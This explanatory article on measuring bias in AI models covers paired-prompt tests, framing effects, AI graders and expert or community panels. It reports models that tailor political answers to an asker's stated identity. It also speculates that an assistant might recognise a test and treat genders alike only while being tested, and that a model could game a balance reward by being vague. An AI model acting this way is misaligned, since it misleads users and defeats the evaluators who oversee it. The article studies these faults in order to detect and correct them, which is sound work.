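AI companies use comparisons mostly to look for political bias. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The prompts in each pair are written from opposing sides of the same issue, such as healthcare policy. A Claude model judged whether the two answers showed similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. The scores for even-handedness were 97 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 95 and 94 percent for two Claude models, 89 percent for GPT-5 and 66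 percent for Llama 4.

For *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions per topic ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. A GPT-5 model scored each answer separately for faults such as one-sided coverage or presenting a political opinion as the answering model's own. OpenAI also compared average scores across the five versions and found that strongly charged liberal questions reduced its models' objectivity the most.

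OpenAI also applied this method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than one answer in 10,000 showed signs of political bias. Few users ask politically slanted questions, which helps keep the figure low. But answers in real traffic have no matched counterpart, so the estimate would not include bias that appears only in comparison.

Paired grading can also miss bias if it looks for the wrong difference. Phan and colleagues gave models the same instruction about pairs such as socialism and capitalism, or Obama and Reagan. When they asked GPT-5.5 to attack Christianity, it listed harms under ten headings and attributed them to the religion and its institutions, but when they asked it to attack Islam, it declined to make a "blanket attack" and blamed particular governments, movements and interpretations. It is reasonable to distinguish a religion from its worst followers,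 but GPT-5.5 was biased in doing so only for Islam.

They scored each pair for symmetry of framing, using a list of 38 techniques. GPT-5.5 scored 38 percent, where 100 would mean the grader found no asymmetry in any pair. The same model scored 90 percent when Phan and colleagues ran Anthropic's test. The scales aren't directly comparable, but a model can evidently help both sides about equally and still describe them by different standards.

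Political pairs are less closely matched than gender swaps. The facts in the contact lens story stay the same when the genders are swapped, but Obama and Reagan did different things, so two fair answers about them will differ. The grader has to decide how much of the difference comes from the facts.

### Training a model to be consistent

Phan and colleagues also used comparison to correct a model. For each topic, they generated one left-leaning and one right-leaning text as reference points. An AI judge placed each of the model's answers between them on a five-point scale, and answers near the middle earned the most reward. Because the model could reach the middle by being vague, the researchers multiplied this reward by a score for helpfulness. They also trained the model on other prompts, where they rewarded direct, substantive answers.

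With about 500 prompts of each kind, Qwen3-14B, a small open model, improved from 21 to 62 percent on symmetry of framing and from 52 to 95 percent on helpfulness. It then scored higher on both measures than every leading model tested.

"Balanced" here means halfway between two texts that another model wrote. If the left-leaning text is mild and the right-leaning one is extreme, the midpoint will lean right, as Phan and colleagues acknowledge.

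A developer could try something similar with "abuse" by rewarding an assistant for giving the same answer when the genders change. In the invented example, that might close the gap between 124 cases and 82, but the assistant could do so by labeling 124 cases as abuse for each gender, 82 for each, or none at all.

### Consistent and wrong

If an assistant answered "boundary issue" for all 400 versions of the stories, no pair would differ. A tester who looked only for differences would give it a perfect score, and so would a regulator who checked only whether men and women were treated equally.

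A similar problem affects political questionnaires. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the Political Compass Test, which places people on left-right and libertarian-authoritarian scales. They tested each model with 300 combinations of language, wording and answer format. In their design, a model that guesses at random or always picks the first option ends up at the centre of both scales. Some of the smallest models landed near the centre, but Debevc and colleagues warn that this may reflect a weak response to the questions rather than moderate opinions.

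One safeguard is to include pairs of cases in which the answer ought to change. For example, one woman's boyfriend glances once at her unlocked phone, while another's searches her phone every night and sulks if she objects. An assistant with a sound concept should give the two women noticeably different advice, and one that calls both cases "a boundary issue" fails even if it treats men and women alike. Someone still has to decide which differences ought to matter, and a social worker's knowledge is useful for that.

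Comparing several assistants can also reveal a fault that one of them shows consistently, but not a fault they all share. Shared faults are quite possible when developers train their assistants on much of the same text.

### When the user's words change the answer

A tester can also keep the situation fixed and vary how the user describes it. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) did this for politics with a test called POLI-SHIFT, which put questions on ten topics to ten models. In one part of the test, each question had two versions that used the vocabulary of opposing sides, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". The researchers asked each version five times and placed the answers on a five-point scale.

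Each of the ten models moved, on average, towards the side whose vocabulary the question used, and the mean shift across all ten was 0.74 points. The seven open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, changed sides in 16.9 percent of pairs, compared with 4.2 percent for the three closed models. Among the closed models, when answers were multiple-choice, GPT-6 Luna changed sides in 20.9 percent of pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in less than 1 percent.

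The paired terms are not exact synonyms. Calling someone "illegal" accuses them of breaking the law, while calling them "undocumented" doesn't, so a model may have some reason to answer differently. Some of the reversals may also be chance, since models sometimes give contradictory answers to the same question. But chance would not shift all ten models in the predicted direction, so the average shift is stronger evidence than the number of reversals.

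POLI-SHIFT measured political positions, but it did so by varying value-laden words, so it is closer to a test of defective concepts than most political tests are. Two women in the same situation might write "he monitors my phone" and "we share our phones". If an assistant follows their wording, it may tell the first about control and the second about communication. Each reply would fit the description it answered, so neither woman would have reason to suspect a defect. A woman who has never heard of coercive control is also the least likely to use the words that would prompt an assistant to mention it.

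### Answers that depend on who seems to be asking

Models may also respond to signs that someone is testing them. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, collected 30,990 responses from six models to standard political questionnaires, varying only what the asker said about themselves. When the asker said nothing, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' answers than to Republicans' on 70 to 77 percent of the 500 most partisan survey questions. When the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, this fell to 14 to 43 percent. When the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat, it rose only to 85 to 93 percent.

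Törnberg and Schimmel suspected that the models already assumed the unnamed asker was on the left. In a follow-up, 94 percent of the models' descriptions of that person mentioned a researcher, a pollster or an academic. When the asker claimed to be a university researcher, the answers barely changed. When asked which answer the unnamed person wanted to hear, the models chose the Democratic one 75 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent for an asker who said they were progressive and 19 percent for one who said they were conservative.

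This is good evidence that models adapt to a stated identity, but weaker evidence about the default, because a model's account of its own assumptions may not match what produced its answer. The models may have assumed that an unknown person would want whatever answer they were about to give. The shift for progressives could also be small because the answers were already so far left that they had little room to move.

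An assistant given 200 tidy stories about "abuse" may recognise them as a test. If it realises that the test is checking for gender bias, it might treat men and women alike during the test and differently afterwards. Testers can reduce this risk by copying the length, spelling and digressions of real messages, and by varying who appears to be asking. *Qistas* varies whether the asker is neutral, an insider or an outsider to the group in question, and includes this in the request itself instead of announcing it beforehand.

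### AI systems as graders

A test with 1,350 pairs produces 2,700 answers for every model, so testers usually have another model grade them. In Anthropic's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 in 92 percent of judgments about whether a pair was even-handed, and with another Claude model in 94 percent. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed in 85 percent. AI graders are therefore consistent, but perhaps partly because they share the same idea of what neutral language sounds like.

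Automated graders can also make mistakes that people notice only by reading the answers. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one was polite and neutral but had not done what the user asked. Anthropic found this by checking by hand after GPT-5 and another grader disagreed about Llama 4.

A model used as a grader may have the defect it is meant to detect. In the study by Si and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro graded the replies of ten models, including its own. Its own replies about couples put all the blame on male narrators 89 percent of the time and on female narrators 67 percent of the time. A phrase such as "your girlfriend" in a reply could indicate that the narrator was a man, so the same double standard might have affected Gemini's scores. The study's main figures can't show whether any such effect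 made the measured gap too large or too small.

GPT-5.5 likewise graded itself in the study by Phan and colleagues. It gave itself a lower score for symmetry than it gave Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the models' ranking stayed the same when other leading models did the grading. This suggests that GPT-5.5 did not favour itself, but the graders could still all be making the same errors.

Macmillan-Scott and colleagues had three AI judges rate written answers and compared the results with human ratings of 200 of them. The combined AI rating was within one point of the human rating 95 percent of the time, but was on the same side of the issue only 80.5 percent of the time. The share of written answers in which the open-weight models changed sides ranged from 7.8 to 20.5 percent, depending on the judge. The average shift hardly depended on the judge, so AI judges may be safer for measuring a general tendency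 than for counting individual failures.

A tester can check a grader for a double standard by swapping the genders in a finished reply and seeing whether the score changes. But a grader that treats "boundary issue" as a neutral description of nightly surveillance will pass this check, because it will accept the phrase for both men and women.

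## How expert audits and panels can be built

A comparison can show that an assistant calls men's behavior "abuse" more readily than women's, but someone still has to judge which word fits each case. In an expert audit, a company gives a few specialists the assistant's answers and written instructions for judging them. It can also convene a panel, choosing members with different backgrounds and combining their verdicts by a set procedure. Many projects do both, since panel members need instructions too.

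### Published tests that companies leave unused

Reusing a published test would be the cheapest option. For *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 people whose work included checking language-model systems for representational harm. A system causes this harm when it portrays a social group less favourably than others, demeans it or fails to recognise that it exists. This includes stereotyped concepts, but an assistant can play down the surveillance of one woman without demeaning women in general.

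All 12 interviewees described problems that kept them from using published datasets or tools, and no more than two of them used the same one. They often doubted that a test measured what it was supposed to. One had looked into a dataset for finding gender bias in hate-speech detectors and found that many of the samples merely contained words about gender. *Gaps Between Research and Practice When Measuring Representational Harms* (2024), an earlier account of the same interviews, reports that 11 of the 12 raised such doubts. Eleven also found tests too general for their product, and six were wary of public tests because a model might have seen the questions during training.

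Others did not know what to do with a test's score. One asked, "when will this number become problematic?" Another's employer preferred software-style checks, with perhaps 30 cases that must never fail, over a large benchmark. Some had no time to search for existing tests, and some put off measuring harms they had no way to fix.

These interviews can't show how common the problems are. The researchers sent 73 cold emails, which led to one interview, and people who had struggled with published tests may have been more willing to talk. But the complaints are specific enough to be useful in designing an audit. An audit of "abuse" needs a stated definition, cases that resemble the product's own conversations, and results a developer can use to decide what to change.

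### Choosing a reading of the concept

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluating generative AI is a measurement problem like those social scientists face when measuring ideology or democracy. They separate four levels: the background concept (everything people mean by a word), the systematized concept (the explicit definition a researcher adopts for one purpose), the measurement instruments (the rubric, instructions and formulas that apply the definition), and the measurements (the results). Harvey and colleagues observe that test designers often go straight from the word to the instrument. Nobody can then work out how well the test performs, because its designers haven't defined what it should measure.

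For the phone case, an auditor would first write down the competing interpretations of "abuse": that it requires fear, that a sustained pattern of monitoring without consent is enough, or that a single act of monitoring counts. She would look for these interpretations in law, clinical guidelines and everyday usage, and ask people who hold each one what is wrong with the others.

She then states which reading the test assumes and why. If the assistant's job is to warn people early, she might choose the sustained pattern, because some women under surveillance are not yet afraid.

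People without technical training can contribute much at this stage. Wallach and colleagues mention policymakers, users and members of marginalised communities, who may find it easier to argue with a definition than with a scoring formula. A survivor might object that she had always "consented" to her partner's checks because refusing led to a night of shouting. The auditor would then have to rewrite the definition before anyone labelled an answer.

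### From a definition to a rubric

Next, the auditor turns the definition into features that a rater can find in an answer, which Wallach and colleagues call indicators. In their example, the concept is text that demeans a social group, and the indicators include likening the group to an animal or a disease. For the phone case, raters might record whether the answer presents the checking as something the boyfriend does or as a shared misunderstanding, and whether it recommends a talk without warning that he may retaliate. The instructions need examples and counterexamples of each indicator.

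If raters also record what the user said, the auditor can calculate results under more than one definition of abuse without anyone rereading the answers. Suppose 70 answers use a mild phrase such as "boundary issue" for a sustained pattern of surveillance, and in 30 of those conversations the user also says she is afraid. Those 30 answers are defective whether or not abuse requires fear, while the other 40 are defective only if it doesn't. A developer can fix the 30 immediately while still debating whether the other 40 need fixing.

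A rubric also improves when its designers read real failures. Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (2024), in *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases*, developed a rubric for bias in the answers of Med-PaLM 2, Google's medical language model. They consulted nine equity experts and held focus groups with five physicians. They also studied the model's faulty answers, found that it sometimes accepted a biased premise in the question, and added this failure to the rubric.

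The final rubric listed six kinds of bias. Raters using it reported much more bias than raters in earlier research, who had answered a single question about demographic bias. Some of the increase may be spurious, because raters who could report only bias may have marked merely poor answers as biased.

### Sampling, labelling and settling disputes

Prakash and colleagues ran an audit similar to the phone case, on technology-facilitated abuse. They gathered 1,183 questions from research papers, Reddit and Quora, and kept the 385 in which someone sought technical help with abuse by a partner. From these they selected 193 that together covered every type and means of abuse on their list. Sampling this way includes rare situations, but the resulting percentages don't describe what users typically encounter.

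In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) propose estimating how often users meet a fault by multiplying the failure rate by how often the topic comes up in real use. If an assistant mishandles 20 percent of questions about hidden trackers, and one conversation in 10,000 concerns hidden trackers, users meet the fault in about one conversation in 50,000.

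The two raters in the audit by Prakash and colleagues first agreed on about three outside sources per question for checking the answers, such as guidance from organisations that support survivors. Each then rated answers alone and wrote down reasons. On a trial set of 30 answers, their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.75 for completeness and 0.73 for safety. They divided the remaining answers between them, and each reviewed the other's ratings.

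However, both raters in the trial judged all 30 answers completely accurate, so the trial could not show whether they would agree on what counts as an inaccuracy. In the full audit, they found inaccuracies in 44 to 62 percent of answers, depending on the model. An auditor can test this agreement beforehand by including faulty answers in the trial set.

Raters should label alone, because discussing the answers first gives the first speaker too much influence and hides how much the raters would have disagreed. The auditor then sorts the disagreements by cause. If one rater took "set some limits together" to mean shared blame and the other did not, a clearer instruction will settle it. But two raters may understand the instructions and still disagree about whether an answer should have used the word "abuse". A third rater's vote would produce a label without resolving that disagreement, so the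 auditor should report such cases as disputed and give both sides' reasons.

Few published tests disclose their limits this clearly. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks and found that 79 percent relied on pass-or-fail rates and only 34 percent documented their blind spots. In the phone case, an honest auditor would report that she counted a sustained pattern as abuse, and would list what she left out, such as languages other than English.

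### What twenty readers would catch

An audit by two or three people depends on which defects they can notice. A panel adds more readers, and a hypothetical calculation shows when that helps.

Suppose each lay reader has a 10 percent chance of noticing a defect in an answer. The chance that a panel of 20 independent readers all miss it is 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 12 percent, so the panel catches it about 88 percent of the time.

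Now suppose that no lay reader can see half of the defects, because the answers use phrases they all find natural, and that each reader notices each of the other defects 20 percent of the time. An average reader still notices 10 percent of all defects, but the panel of 20 catches only 49 percent, and adding lay readers cannot raise that above 50 percent. A company that measured only the average reader's detection rate could not tell this situation from the previous one.

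If the company adds five specialists who each notice 30 percent of defects of either kind, the whole panel catches about 92 percent. The specialists help mostly by noticing defects that the lay readers can't. If each specialist instead notices 60 percent of one half of the defects and none of the other half, their average is still 30 percent, but the panel's result depends on which half they miss. The panel stays at about 50 percent if they miss the same half as the lay readers, and reaches 99 percent if they miss the half that lay readers can see. A specialist who shares the public's idea of a "boundary" therefore adds little, even if she is highly skilled in other ways.

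False alarms also add up. If 20 readers each wrongly flag 5 percent of sound answers, independently of one another, 64 percent of sound answers will get at least one flag. Suppose 10 of 100 answers are defective and each reader notices any given defect 10 percent of the time, as before. The panel would flag about nine defective answers and 58 sound ones, and someone would have to adjudicate all 67.

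The company could require more than one flag before it looks at an answer. The table shows the effect for the same 20 readers.

| Flags required | Defective answers caught | Sound answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 64% |
| 2 | 61% | 26% |
| 3 | 32% | 8% |
| 11 (a majority) | almost none | almost none |

### Majority, groups or discussion

A majority vote discards nearly everything that a panel finds when only a few of its members notice each defect.

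The choice of rule also depends on why the company consults people. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for the people whose ratings developers use to train language models. They may extend the designers' judgement, provide independent evidence about some moral or social fact, or have the authority to decide as representatives of the wider population.

If raters are there to apply the designers' judgement to more cases, any departure from the designers' instructions is a mistake, and a majority vote is a sensible way to correct it. If raters are there to provide evidence, one informed objection can outweigh 19 approvals, and the auditor should find out what the objector knows. If raters have the authority to decide, the concern is whether the right people had a say, and a better-informed outsider can't simply overrule them.

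Coyne recommends splitting a rating task into its dimensions and choosing a role for each. Prakash and colleagues divided their task similarly, and had survivors rather than experts judge whether the advice was practical because only people with that experience could know. One survivor doubted that getting a separate phone plan would be easy when a spouse was paying the bills, and expected an argument about the reason for getting one.

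The survivors were no more confident about following the answers that experts rated perfect than about following the others. Only 22 answers were rated perfect, so the study could easily have missed a difference, but the result doesn't support using the experts' ratings in place of the survivors'.

A panel can also report its verdicts by group. Suppose 20 people read an answer that calls nightly phone-checking "a boundary issue", and four of them have lived with a controlling partner. If only those four flag it, a majority vote would hide the fact that every survivor objected, but a breakdown by group would show it. If four flags were assigned to the 20 people at random, the chance of them falling on those four would be 1 in 4,845. But an auditor who tries many groupings on many answers will eventually find a striking pattern by luck, so she should choose the groups before she sees the verdicts.

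Panel members can learn from each other through discussion, but they may also change their minds because someone is confident or senior. If 20 members give the same verdict after a discussion, one person may have persuaded the rest.

The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, reduces this risk by keeping members anonymous to one another. They judge alone, read a summary of everyone's reasons, and judge again. The judgments from both rounds are worth keeping for an audit. If three members flag an answer in the first round and none do in the second, the auditor should read the reasons that persuaded them, because the three may have been right.

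### Physicians, equity experts and the public

To study Med-PaLM 2, Pfohl and colleagues recruited a mixed panel of 11 physicians, nine experts in health equity and 262 members of the American public, whom they call consumers. Five of the equity experts also had medical training. The panel produced 17,099 ratings of bias in medical answers, with bias defined to include missing or inaccurate information as well as stereotyped concepts.

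All three groups rated answers to 240 questions, some of them ordinary medical questions and others that the researchers had written to provoke bias. Physicians reported bias in 7.8 percent of their ratings and equity experts in 22 percent. When the researchers took a majority vote within each group, consumers reported more bias than either. Consumers may have noticed bias that the professionals missed, or they may have flagged an answer whenever they felt unsure. Pfohl and colleagues could not tell which, because they had no agreed set of correct labels.

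Consumers' ratings also varied by age and race. Younger people reported more bias than older people, especially stereotyping, a lack of inclusiveness, and a failure to mention social causes of poor health. Black participants reported bias significantly more often than white participants, while men and women did not differ significantly. The researchers assigned answers at random, so differences in what people read are unlikely to explain these gaps. A panel of mostly older white people would probably have reported less bias in the same answers, using the same rubric.

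Agreement within each group was poor by Krippendorff's alpha, and lowest among consumers. It was somewhat better by Randolph's kappa, which assumes a different rate of chance agreement. Alpha can also be low because faults are rare, so the low values don't prove that the raters were careless.

The researchers also gave the professionals nine questions from earlier research on false beliefs about race in medicine. Five physicians and five equity experts rated each answer. One of Med-PaLM 2's answers repeated a misconception about differences in skin thickness between Black and white patients. Only one physician and one equity expert flagged it, so a majority vote in either group would have passed it. If each rater had a 20 percent chance of noticing such a fault, at least one of five would flag it 67 percent of the time, but a majority would do so only about 6 percent of the time. Specialists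 could have looked up this factual error, and a defect in a moral or social concept would probably be harder to spot.

In Pfohl and colleagues' panel, physicians and equity experts typically spent a little over a minute on each rating. At that rate, all the professional ratings would have taken roughly 300 hours, and probably more, since some took far longer than the median. Consumers typically spent 13 minutes on three answers, about four times as long per answer. Fatigue or haste may explain some of what the professionals missed, and Pfohl and colleagues suggest fewer ratings per task as one remedy.

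Recruiting affected people can be fairly cheap. Prakash and colleagues paid 1,133 people 40 cents each to complete a screening survey, then paid the 114 survivors in the final sample $3.50 each to rate five answers. The total was about $850 for 570 ratings, excluding fees and the researchers' time, and more than half of it was spent on screening to find the survivors.

### One representative with authority

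A company could let a group appoint someone to judge on its behalf, instead of averaging the judgments of many members. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) tested this with three disability organisations: one for people with visual impairments and one for people of short stature, both in Kenya, and one for little people in the United States. The study looked at images rather than advice, but the faults included stereotyped ideas of a group, which are also a common defect in concepts.

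Each organisation had already chosen a lead, who worked with members to decide how they wanted to be shown. Together they assembled 400 photographs with descriptions. The Kenyan organisation of people with visual impairments wanted pictures to show a braille device correctly. It also wanted them to show blind students in classrooms and careers, because many people in Kenya think that educating blind students is pointless. A checker looking only for errors would have missed this second requirement.

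The researchers then had AI systems generate about 300 images per community, and the lead rated each from 1 to 5. They deliberately used a single rater, citing Coyne's idea of authority. The lead had earned the right to speak for the others through the earlier consensus-building, so extra raters would not simply have made the verdict more accurate.

This arrangement respects a group's own decisions, but it hides any disagreement that remained after the group reached consensus. The lead of the Kenyan organisation for people with visual impairments also changed some ratings when rating images a second time, and the two sets of ratings had a weighted kappa of 0.54. The leads gave one overall score because they could not consistently separate how an image represented people from how well the system had drawn it. Splitting the task into dimensions, as Coyne recommends, would have been difficult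 for them.

The approach is harder to apply to the phone case. Disabled people can reasonably claim the final say over pictures of themselves. A survivors' organisation could appoint someone to rate answers about surveillance, but she would have no authority to speak for the boyfriend or for couples who happily share passwords.

### Does the choice of panel decide the result?

The choice of panel can greatly affect an audit's findings, but it doesn't always. In the medical study, equity experts reported bias nearly three times as often as physicians on the same 240 questions, so choosing between the two groups would largely have determined the finding. On the larger collection of questions written to provoke bias, the rates were similar, at 14.1 percent for physicians and 12.6 percent for equity experts.

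Defenders of expert panels reply that without a panel, a few engineers or an automated grader will decide what counts as abuse, and outsiders will find it harder to see who decided. That is a reason to convene a panel, but it doesn't make any particular panel trustworthy.

An auditor can limit the problem by announcing the panel's composition and voting rule before anyone reads the answers, publishing results by group, and having a second panel judge some of the same answers. If physicians and equity experts give different verdicts, a developer can see that the finding depends on who judged, and ask each group for reasons. These measures work better when the panel's verdicts are treated as evidence than when the panel claims authority, because naming the members doesn't give them the right to decide for people who never chose them.

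### Keeping up with new models

Audits are also slow. Prakash and colleagues tested versions of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 from August 2024 and February 2025, but their paper did not appear until February 2026. By then, a developer could fairly say the findings described old products.

An auditor can reuse the definition, questions and rubric for the next model, and can label fewer answers once she knows what to look for. After auditing one model on the full set of questions, Prakash and colleagues rated 49 answers from each of the other three and found no new kinds of error. But a sample built around known errors may miss new ones in a later model.

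Another reply is to train a model on the panel's ratings. The researchers who worked with the disability organisations trained a scorer for each lead and found that improvement levelled off after about 300 ratings. On new images, Kendall's tau between each scorer's ranking and its lead's ranged from 0.22 to 0.50, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Used as filters, the scorers let through 20 to 50 percent of the images that leads had rated poor, compared with 95 to 100 percent for the same model without this training. They also rejected 10 to 31 percent of the good images.

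Scorers this imprecise could help a company decide which answers people should read first, but they couldn't replace human readers. They would also carry the panel's mistakes over to every later model. A company that uses a scorer should keep asking people who had no part in training it to check a random sample of the answers it approves.
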